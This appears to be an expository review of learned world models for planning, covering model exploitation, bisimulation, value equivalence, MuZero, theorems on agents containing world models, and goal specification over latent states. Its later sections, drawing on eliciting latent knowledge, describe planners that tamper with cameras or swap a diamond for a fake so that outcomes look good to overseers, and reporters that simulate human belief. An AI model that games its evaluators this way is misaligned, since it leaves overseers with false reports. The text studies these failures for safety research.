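A planner picks the plan with the lowest predicted cost, so it tends to pick plans whose costs the model underestimates. This problem is called model exploitation. Suppose 300 candidate plans are equally good and the model's errors in their costs are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The lowest predicted cost will be about 0.29 below the plan's true cost. If some of the plans are bad, a large enough error can make one of them look best. For example, a model trained on recordings in which a robot arm never hits the table may predict that the arm can pass through it, and the planner will choose that route because it is the shortest.

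You and colleagues prove a limit on the damage. Let D(u) be the true cost of plan u and D̂(u) its predicted cost, and let û be the plan with the lowest predicted cost and u* the best plan. Then

D(û) − D(u*) ≤ 2 × the largest |D̂(u) − D(u)| among the candidates

Suppose plan A has a true cost of 1.0 and a predicted cost of 1.4, while plan B has a true cost of 1.8 and a predicted cost of 1.3. The planner chooses B and loses 0.8. The largest prediction error is 0.5, so the theorem's upper bound on the loss is 1.0.

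Planning can go wrong when the model underestimates a bad plan's cost or overestimates the best plan's cost. Overestimating the cost of any other plan is harmless. You and colleagues call a bad plan with a low predicted cost a hole, and write that only underestimated costs do harm, but their inequality also contains a term for overestimating the best plan's cost. In the example, both errors were needed to make B look better than A. They suggest collecting data in the regions where holes occur, or penalizing plans that stray far from the training data.

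### Why low prediction error need not mean good control

Developers often select a model by its average prediction error on recordings left out of training. This average limits the planner's errors only if planning stays within the range of the recordings. For example, if the planner visits no state more than 25 times as often as the recordings do, its average squared error is at most 25 times the average squared error on the recordings. Unfamiliar actions can easily lead the planner to states that the recordings never contain, and then the average sets no limit on its error.

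You et al. tested this with models similar to LeWorldModel on Push-T and Two-Room. On Push-T, three training runs with a one-step loss ended with validation errors of 0.0089, 0.0101 and 0.0103, but their success rates ranged from 78 to 92 per cent. Across all the runs, success had a rank correlation of 0.024 with validation error and 0.62 with a score that compared rollouts with actual outcomes on states the planner can reach. Within one run, the checkpoint with the lowest validation error succeeded 90 per cent of the time, and the checkpoint one epoch earlier succeeded 98 per cent.

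These results are good evidence against using small differences in prediction error to choose between models. They are weaker evidence about large differences, because the three Push-T errors were close together and there were only three runs per setting. You et al. prove that a low average error guarantees nothing once planning leaves the data. They also state that the correlation tends to zero there, but this does not follow from their proof, since a correlation could still exist in practice. Their alternative score did not help select better models in these runs either.

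Their linear simulations with controlled nonlinearity support the mechanism more directly. The planner lost nothing if its actions kept it near the training data or if the system was exactly linear. When neither was true, its loss rose from 0.61 to 11.9 as the nonlinearity increased. The theoretical limits at those two levels of nonlinearity were 20.5 and 564, so the theory explains the cause of the loss much better than it predicts the size.

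Control can also succeed despite poor predictions. TD-MPC2 earned high rewards even though its rollouts were inaccurate. When an agent is trained for one task, most of what it predicts badly may be irrelevant to that task.

### Merging states safely and fatally

Klindt and colleagues proved that, for some cost functions, recovering the state up to a rotation is enough for optimal planning, but a task may require less. In *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, Kim (2026) argues that a latent state should keep the information its purpose requires and discard information that interferes with that purpose.

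Bisimulation is a strict test of which states an agent can treat as one. Two states are bisimilar if every action yields the same expected reward in both and leads with the same probabilities to the same groups of bisimilar states. Merging them cannot change the value of any plan. Because the definition depends on rewards, two states can be bisimilar for one task and not for another.

Suppose a robot faces a table with two white bottles, one of milk and one of bleach, and the labels are legible in its camera images. Its first task is to clear the table, with a reward of 1 for each bottle it puts in a crate. Its second task is to serve a glass of milk, with a reward of 1 for milk and −100 for bleach.

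| State | First task: crate either bottle | Second task: pour from the left | Second task: pour from the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk on the left | 1 | 1 | −100 |
| Bleach on the left | 1 | −100 | 1 |
| The two merged, if equally common | 1 | −49.5 | −49.5 |

For the first task, the two states are bisimilar, so an encoder can ignore the labels without losing anything the planner needs. For the second, a planner with the merged state computes an expected reward of −49.5 for pouring from either bottle and does not pour, although a planner that kept the labels could get a reward of 1 every time.

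An uneven mixture is worse. If the milk stood on the left in 995 of 1,000 recordings, the predicted reward for pouring from the left is 0.995 − 0.5 = 0.495, so the planner pours from the left and serves bleach in one of every 200 glasses. A better search would not prevent this, because the latent state no longer contains the labels.

### Value equivalence

Bisimulation compares states, while value equivalence compares models. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, start from the Bellman update, the calculation that many planners repeat to find out how good each state is:

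T_π v(s) = E[r(s, a) + γ v(s′)]

The policy π chooses the action a, r is the reward, v assigns a number to every state, and γ is a discount factor below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The expectation averages over the policy's actions and the next states s′. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions v if they give the same update for every pairing of a policy and a function from those sets.

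A value-equivalent model can be wrong about where actions lead. In a maze with one rewarded square, the best achievable value of a square d steps from the goal is γᵈ, where γ is the discount factor. If γ = 0.9, every square three steps away has a value of 0.729. A model that predicts one of these squares when the action leads to another still gives the correct update for this value function.

This freedom shrinks as the model has to give correct updates for more policies and functions. With 10 states and 4 actions, the transition probabilities contain 360 free numbers. Grimm and colleagues show that at most 200 remain free if the updates must be correct for four suitably different policies and five independent functions. With the same four policies and ten independent functions, none remain free, and only the true transition probabilities satisfy all the requirements. Value equivalence can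 therefore require anything from a rough model of one task to a complete model of the environment's transitions.

### MuZero and TD-MPC2

MuZero is the best-known agent whose model aims only at what planning needs. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built it from three networks. The first encodes past observations into a latent state. The second takes a latent state and an action, and predicts the reward and the next latent state. The third predicts the value of a latent state and the probability of choosing each action. Training rolls the model out for five steps along recorded actions and minimises

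L = Σₖ (reward error + value error + policy error)

plus a small penalty on large weights. The reward targets come from the recording. The policy targets record how often a tree search tried each action, and the value targets are the final result of a board game or, in Atari, the next few rewards plus the search's estimate of what follows. No term requires the latent state to match the environment state or to contain enough information to redraw the image.

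MuZero set a new record across 57 Atari games. In Go, chess and shogi it matched AlphaZero, which had been given the rules. Its model of Go still worked in much deeper searches than those used in training. With up to 10 seconds per move, compared with about 0.1 seconds in training, MuZero planned as well as AlphaZero did with the exact rules. In Atari, the benefit of further search levelled off at around 100 simulated sequences per decision.

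TD-MPC2 applies a related idea to continuous control. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider describe it as reward-driven and reconstruction-free, and Kim groups it with MuZero as value equivalent. That label fits TD-MPC2 less closely than MuZero, because TD-MPC2 also trains each predicted latent state to match the encoding of the next observation, as a JEPA does. It plans by searching over short action sequences and uses its value estimate to account for rewards after the last step.

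*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) shows that, under a smoothness assumption, minimising a variant of MuZero's loss also reduces the model's error in the values of the behaviour policy. This isn't enough for optimal planning, which is guaranteed if the model has correct values for every deterministic policy. However, the data come only from policies the agent has used.

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) measured the difference on Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and the Atari game Breakout. The model accurately predicted the rewards of the agent's own behaviour for one step, but its errors grew steadily over five or ten steps and were larger for action sequences that the agent was less likely to choose. The paper also tested the learned model in a search that explored all actions equally and used random rollouts in place of the value network. This search failed completely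 in Lunar Lander and Breakout, and in Cart Pole it did much worse than the same search with the true environment.

Guiding the search with MuZero's own policy network improved the results. In Cart Pole, He and colleagues found that the guided search also made smaller value errors, because it spent more time on familiar actions. The policy network therefore seems to protect MuZero from model exploitation, but also to make very different, better plans harder to find. The experiment removed the value network to isolate the model, so the results understate what the complete agent can do. With the value network in place, search improved on the policy alone in all three environments.

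### Whether a general agent can avoid a world model

An agent with one task can discard much of the information about its environment, but an agent that has to achieve many different goals can discard less. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can emerge from perceiving and acting without explicit internal representations. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) defend the opposite view with a theorem in *General agents contain world models*.

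They assume that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that every state is reachable from every other, and that the transition probabilities never change. The agent observes the state directly and chooses its actions deterministically. Its goals are sequences of up to n subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The agent's choices then determine an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with

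|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The proof gives a procedure for extracting these estimates. Suppose an observer wants to know how often a door opens when a robot pushes it:

1. The observer fixes a number of pushes N and a threshold k.
2. The observer gives the robot a choice of two goals. It can signal with one action and then have the door open at most k times in N pushes, or signal with another action and have it open more than k times.
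3. The robot's first action shows which goal it has chosen.
4. The observer raises k from 0 to N and finds the first k at which the robot chooses "at most k". Dividing this k by N gives the estimate.

The robot cannot influence how often the door opens, so it can only bet on the more likely outcome. If the true probability is 0.7 and N is 10, the chance of at most six openings is 0.35 and the chance of at most seven is 0.62. An optimal robot switches at k = 7, which gives an estimate of 0.7. A robot with δ = 0.5 might switch at any k from 6 to 8.

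Ten pushes correspond to a goal depth of 21. If an agent has δ = 0.1 and goals up to depth 101, its implicit estimate of a transition probability of 0.5 must be within about 0.07 of the true value. For a transition with a probability of 0.001, the same agent's estimate can be off by about 0.005, nearly five times the probability. A competent agent may therefore have no information about rare events such as the misplaced bottle of bleach.

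Richens and colleagues also tested the extraction on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem did not guarantee accurate estimates, but the estimates were still accurate on average and improved as the agents mastered longer goals. A second theorem shows that if an agent pursues only the immediate result of its next action, its policy need not contain any information about the transition probabilities.

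The theorem refutes only part of Brooks's position. It shows that the policy contains information about the environment, but not that the agent represents this information explicitly or plans with it. The goals used to extract the information are also close to direct questions about probabilities, so it is less surprising that the policy of an agent good at them must contain the answers.

### Recovering a model from Q-values

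Many agents learn Q-values, which estimate the total discounted reward of taking an action in a given state and then following a policy. In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) ask when these values determine the environment's transitions. For a goal g with reward r, the Bellman equation can be written

Q(s, a, g) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) M(s′, g)

M(s′, g) = r(s′, g) + γ V(s′, g)

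where the sum is over the next states s′ and V is the value of a state under the policy. Q-learning uses observed transitions to find Q. Their method, P-learning, holds Q fixed and adjusts a model P until the two sides agree.

Each goal contributes one equation. Suppose a push can lead to states A, B or C. For the first goal, these states have M-values of 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and the push has a Q-value of 0.75. The probability of A must then be 0.5, but the equation does not determine how the other half divides between B and C. If the second goal has M-values of 0, 1 and 0 and a Q-value of 0.3, then B has a probability of 0.3 and C has a probability of 0.2.

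In a finite environment with random transitions, as many goals as states are enough for almost all choices of reward. If the transitions are deterministic, one goal is almost always enough. The maze with one rewarded square is an exception because it has ties, but adding small random rewards to every square would remove the ties. Many policies and discount factors with a single goal do not generally replace several goals.

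The experiments succeeded with fewer goals than the theory requires for continuous environments. In Reacher, an agent learned four goals, all defined by the position of the arm's fingertip. Its Q-values were inaccurate, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the extracted model had an error of only 0.00012. Policies trained entirely inside that model were nearly optimal on new goals, including one that specified the joints' velocities. Across networks of different sizes, agents that earned more reward also yielded more accurate models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between reward and model error.

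Some of this accuracy may not have come from the agents. In the MountainCar task, Letcher and colleagues trained one agent on position goals and another on velocity goals. The two extracted models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. They conclude that agents with different goals can encode similar models. The extraction method could also have caused these shared errors, for instance if its network is biased towards certain smooth functions regardless of the agent. Running P-learning on deliberately wrong Q-values would help distinguish the two explanations.

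### What the theorems establish about learned latent states

Both theorems concern the transition half of a world model. They assume the agent already receives the environment state, so they do not show that an encoder will recover it from images. Letcher and colleagues explicitly exclude partially observable environments and agents without Q-values. The theorems also do not imply that a probe could read the transition probabilities from the network. Richens and colleagues extract these probabilities from the agent's choices alone, and the information behind those choices may be spread across the network in any form.

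*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) seems to close the gap. It extends the theorem to agents that act randomly and see only observations, provided that δ is below 0.5. The result holds even if every state looks the same, because the goals still refer to the true states. After its first action, the agent can move at random and will eventually try the relevant transition often enough. It may achieve the goal without knowing it. It only needs the transition probability to decide which outcome to bet on at the start.

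If the goals refer to observations instead, the theorem fails. In an environment where every state looks the same, an agent can be optimal for all such goals without knowing anything about the hidden states. Cifuentes leaves open which transitions an optimal agent must know in less extreme cases. Agents that learn from unlabelled images usually face this unresolved case. LeWorldModel, for example, receives its goals as images, and no one has yet shown how much of the hidden state an agent must recover to be good at reaching them.

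## Stating goals in terms of learned states

LeWorldModel's planner compares its predictions with the encoding of a goal image, so the user does not need to know what any latent number represents. But an image specifies everything it shows, so a user who wants a pole balanced on a cart, and does not care where the cart is, cannot express that with a single image. Also, only the camera's view has to match the goal image, so an agent could achieve the goal by holding a photograph in front of the lens. Stating the goal in terms of the environment's variables avoids both problems, but someone then has to find those variables in the latent state.

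### Moving a goal to a new model

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent that replaces its model. An ontology is the set of states or objects a model uses to describe its environment. A programmer can write a utility function, which scores how desirable each state is, for an ontology that the programmer understands. If the agent then adopts a better model with different states, the function no longer applies to anything. Goals defined by sensor readings would survive the change, but de Blanc finds them unsatisfactory, because people care about the environment and an agent may manipulate the signal.

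His method looks for a map φ from the new states to the old ones, and a second map back. Each new state gets the utility of the old state that φ maps it to. The search adjusts both maps so that translating a state from either model into the other, taking an action there and translating the result back gives nearly the same prediction as taking the action in the first model.

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes its corridor has four cells and wants to stand at the right end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The corridor actually has five cells. The best map from ten runs matched the two ends correctly, so the goal carried over. It split the new middle cell about evenly between the old second and third cells. If the goal had been the third of the four cells, this map would have given the fourth of the five cells a utility of 1 and the middle cell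 about 0.5, which may not be what the programmer wanted. The method also needs complete transition tables for both models, and de Blanc calls it ad hoc and intractable for large models.

In *Diamond maximizer*, Yudkowsky (2015) chose the goal of making as much diamond as possible, which seems to have an exact definition. In a related article, *ontology identification*, he defines diamond as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, and supposes the programmers know about atoms but not nuclei. Once the agent discovers nuclear physics, its best model no longer contains carbon as a basic object. A sensible agent would redefine carbon as a nucleus with six protons. Yudkowsky calls this utility rebinding and knows of no general formula for it. It can also require a value judgement, such as whether diamond made of the heavier isotope carbon-14 counts.

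He expects the problem to appear as soon as an agent finds a more efficient way to represent diamonds, long before it discovers new physics. A similar problem already occurs when engineers retrain a world model. The new encoder may rotate or scramble the latent state, so that a goal written in the old coordinates refers to something else.

### Goals about things that a camera may not show

In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), John Wentworth describes the same difficulty for human values. People care about trees, cars and other people, all of which they infer from their senses. Their values are therefore functions of latent variables in their models of the world. They also care about the actual state of these things, not only their estimates of it. For example, someone can want a missing friend to be happy even if they will never find out whether the friend is.

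An AI that learns from people's rankings of pictures may learn only what people estimate from the pictures. If people give low rankings to worlds whose news shows mass graves, the AI may conclude that killings are acceptable if they stay out of the news. Some variables in a person's model of the world may also correspond to nothing real, such as the happiness of ghosts. An AI that adopts this model may therefore predict badly, while one with a better model may lack the variables the person cares about. Wentworth is more hopeful about concepts such as "tree", because examining one tree tells us something about others, and any good predictor could use that pattern.

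*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) turns the difficulty into a training problem. In its example, an AI controls a vault that holds a diamond. The AI's predictor receives camera video and a planned sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show. A planner picks actions whose forecast looks good to people. Some of these actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. If the predictor forecasts the video correctly because it has modelled the tampering, its internal state contains information about the tampering. The task is to train a second network, the reporter, to read that state and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

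People can reliably label only the scenes they understand, and two kinds of reporter fit those labels equally well. One, the direct translator, converts the predictor's internal state into human terms. The other, the human simulator, works out what a person would believe after watching the video. Their answers differ only when the video would mislead a person. If some labels are wrong, training favours the human simulator because it reproduces the mistakes.

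Christiano and colleagues propose several remedies and look for a case that defeats each one. They consider penalising complex reporters, but translating a large enough predictor's state may be more complex than simulating a person. The person operating the vault could label the scenes, but this covers only tricks that a person can devise. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss rewarding varied answers, because a human simulator answers "yes" whether the diamond is real or only appears on camera. However, a reporter can earn that reward by answering at random. All these failures are hypothetical, so they show that the remedies are not guaranteed to work, but not how often training would go wrong.

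### How many labels a goal needs

Identifiability can greatly reduce the number of labels. Suppose the latent state is a reversible linear function of n true variables, z = Ls + b, as in dynamics contrastive learning. A person cares about a quantity u that is linear in those variables, u = w · s + c. Substituting s = L⁻¹(z − b) gives

u = v · z + k

where v is a list of n unknown weights and k is an unknown constant. Each labelled example supplies one equation, so n + 1 exact labels determine the readout, provided that the examples vary in every direction of the state.

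For the pendulum, n is 2. The rotated mixture from the first section stores z₁ = 0.6θ + 0.8ω and z₂ = −0.8θ + 0.6ω. A person who wants to read the angle labels three examples:

| Angle θ | Velocity ω | Latent state | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | (0.6, −0.8) | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | (0.8, 0.6) | 0 |

The first row gives k = 0, and the other two give v = (0.6, −0.8). Pendulum A has the latent state (0.92, 0.44), so its readout is 0.6 × 0.92 − 0.8 × 0.44 = 0.20, which is correct. Three examples of a motionless pendulum would not have been enough, because they would leave the effect of velocity undetermined. Real labels contain errors, which matter more when the examples are close together. If two angles are 0.1 apart, an error of 0.02 in one label changes the slope by 0.2.

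Extra latent dimensions do not increase the number of examples needed. If all 192 latent numbers are linear functions of four variables, five examples are still enough, because every other latent state is a weighted combination of those five.

A nonlinear goal needs more labels. For example, keeping the pole upright at any speed might mean minimizing θ². Learning an arbitrary quadratic function takes (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 labelled examples, which is 6 for the pendulum and 5,151 for 100 variables. Learning the angle from three labelled examples and then writing the formula θ² by hand takes fewer labels.

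If the latent state is an arbitrary nonlinear scramble of the true variables, no fixed number of labels is enough to determine how to recover them. However many examples a person labels, the pendulum's latent space still contains a disc with none of them inside. A readout could rotate the points in that disc about its centre, by half a turn near the middle and by less and less towards the edge, before applying the correct mapping. It would agree with every label but give wrong answers inside the disc. If the scramble is known to be smooth, a dense grid of labels leaves only small gaps and gives a good approximation, but a grid with ten values per variable requires 10ⁿ labels for n variables, or a million for six.

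In *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*, Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025) prove a related result for noisy labels. They assume that the human concepts are the true variables and that a model has recovered these up to their order and a separate transformation of each. Their method learns which recovered variable belongs to which concept. When the transformations are linear in a chosen set of features, the number of labels needed for a given accuracy grows roughly logarithmically with the number of variables. However, the recovered variables must be nearly uncorrelated, with correlations below about 0.07 in the simplest case. The label errors must also be random, so the result does not cover observers who make the same mistake every time.

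### Fooled observers, missing variables and new situations

The vault example shows how far linear identifiability can help. Suppose the latent state is a linear function of two variables, d and t. The variable d is 1 if the diamond is in the vault, and t is 1 if someone has tampered with the camera so that it always shows a diamond.

| Diamond d | Tampering t | Correct label | Label from the video |
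|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the examples include no tampering, the readouts d and d + t fit equally well. Adding the case where both variables are 1 leaves only d. An observer who never notices the tampering still labels this case correctly, because the diamond is there. The readout d is then also correct in the remaining case, where d = 0 and t = 1 and the same observer would be wrong. The human simulator is d + t − dt, which is not linear, so restricting the reporter to linear readouts excludes it.

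The restriction does not protect against systematically wrong labels. If a person labels all four cases from the video, the best linear fit is 0.25 + 0.5d + 0.5t. This fit scores an empty vault at 0.75 if the camera has been tampered with and 0.25 if it hasn't, so a planner could raise its score by tampering.

The example also assumes that the encoder has recovered both variables. The identifiability theorems require different environment states to produce different observations, and a perfect fake violates that condition. The encoder would have to infer the theft from earlier frames or from the actions, and its latent state might hold only an uncertain estimate of whether the theft happened. An encoder can also discard a variable that the camera does show, as LeWorldModel did with the ball in Pong. Labels cannot make a goal about the ball readable from a latent state that omits the ball.

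Some goals are hard to specify even with a complete latent state. For example, the tidiness of a room is a nonlinear function of the positions of all the objects in it, one that nobody has a formula for. The n + 1 calculation would give the position of every cup, but the user would still have to define tidiness.

The encoder may also fail in situations unlike its training data. This may have happened in the Reacher experiments, where encoders trained on poses from a policy did poorly on random poses. A readout fitted on familiar scenes can be wrong on other scenes even if it is exactly right on the familiar ones, and a planner tends to choose states whose scores are too high, a problem known as model exploitation.

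### Whether different learners find the same variables

Stating goals would be easier if any good predictor ended up with variables that people also use. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give conditions under which one learner's variable must be a function of another's. Two learners, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the environment, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. Alice's variable is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

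- **Mediation.** Given the variable, X₁ and X₂ are independent.
- **Redundancy.** X₁ alone determines the variable, and so does X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is approximately a natural latent for two well-separated portions of it. Either portion reveals the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the details of one portion carry almost no information about the other.

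If Alice's variable is natural, it is a function of any variable Bob could use to explain the connection between X₁ and X₂. Given Bob's variable, X₁ and X₂ are independent, yet each determines Alice's variable. Two independent quantities can always agree only if their common value is fixed, so Bob's variable must determine Alice's. The converse also holds. Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his variable, so Alice's is guaranteed to be a function of his only if X₁ and X₂ each determine it on their own.

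The theorem tolerates small errors. Wentworth and Lorell consider two batches of 1,000 flips of a coin with unknown bias. The majority result is usually the same in both batches, and knowing one batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the majority in the other. The theorem guarantees that knowing the bias leaves an average uncertainty of at most roughly 0.12 bits about the majority result.

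A guarantee that holds on average can still miss the cases that matter most. Suppose two cameras film the vault and each is wrong about the diamond once in 1,000 scenes. Redundancy then fails by at most about 0.011 bits, even if the errors occur in exactly the scenes with tampering. Wentworth and Lorell also point out that a natural latent need not exist. When one does, the theorem shows that a translation exists but not how to find it, so people still need labels or some other method.

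In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as neural networks grow and learn from more data, their representations approach a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learns from images and another from text. The researchers' main evidence came from 1,024 captioned images. For each one, they found the image's ten nearest neighbours in a vision model and the caption's ten nearest neighbours in a language model, then measured how many the two lists shared. The overlap was greater for more capable language models.

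*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev et al., 2026) reports a score of 0.135 with this method for one pair of models, meaning that their lists shared an average of 1.35 neighbours out of ten. When the collection grew to 15 million examples, the score fell to 0.008, while agreement between models of the same type stayed stable. Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and text models share broad categories but organise the details within them differently.

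Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found a different problem. Some similarity scores rise when networks get wider, even if the networks have nothing in common, and searching more layers for the best match raises them further. They corrected for this by shuffling the pairs to find the score expected by chance. The correlation between similarity and language ability then fell from 0.86 to 0.45 when similarity was measured by the overall arrangement of the representations, but stayed near 0.85 when it was measured by shared neighbours. They propose that networks converge on which examples are close together, but not on the distances between them. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction can remove a global trend when applied to the best match over many layers, so global convergence remains an open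 question.

Some of the similarity may not come from learning about the world. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), untrained language models had a similarity of 0.864, compared with 0.612 after training, which suggests that the similarity comes from their shared architecture. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but finds no consensus on what the representations converge to.

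Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, tested the idea on versions of DINO-WM with different frozen image encoders. During training, the transition models built on transformer encoders generally came to share more neighbours, while the one built on ResNet, a convolutional network, remained dissimilar to them. They then joined the first three layers of one transition model to the last three of another with small trained adapters. The combined models reached 72 to 90 per cent of goals in a simple maze, but only 0 to 64 per cent in a task with a wall. The results support partial compatibility between some models.

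Shared neighbours are also not enough for the n + 1 calculation, which needs a linear relation to the true variables. The pendulum's cubic mixture keeps very similar states close together, but no linear readout recovers the angle from it exactly. Agreement between models also does not ensure that they contain what a person cares about. Even if all the PokeWorld models that did not have to predict touch agreed perfectly, a user could not fit a linear readout for a goal that depends on an object's stiffness.
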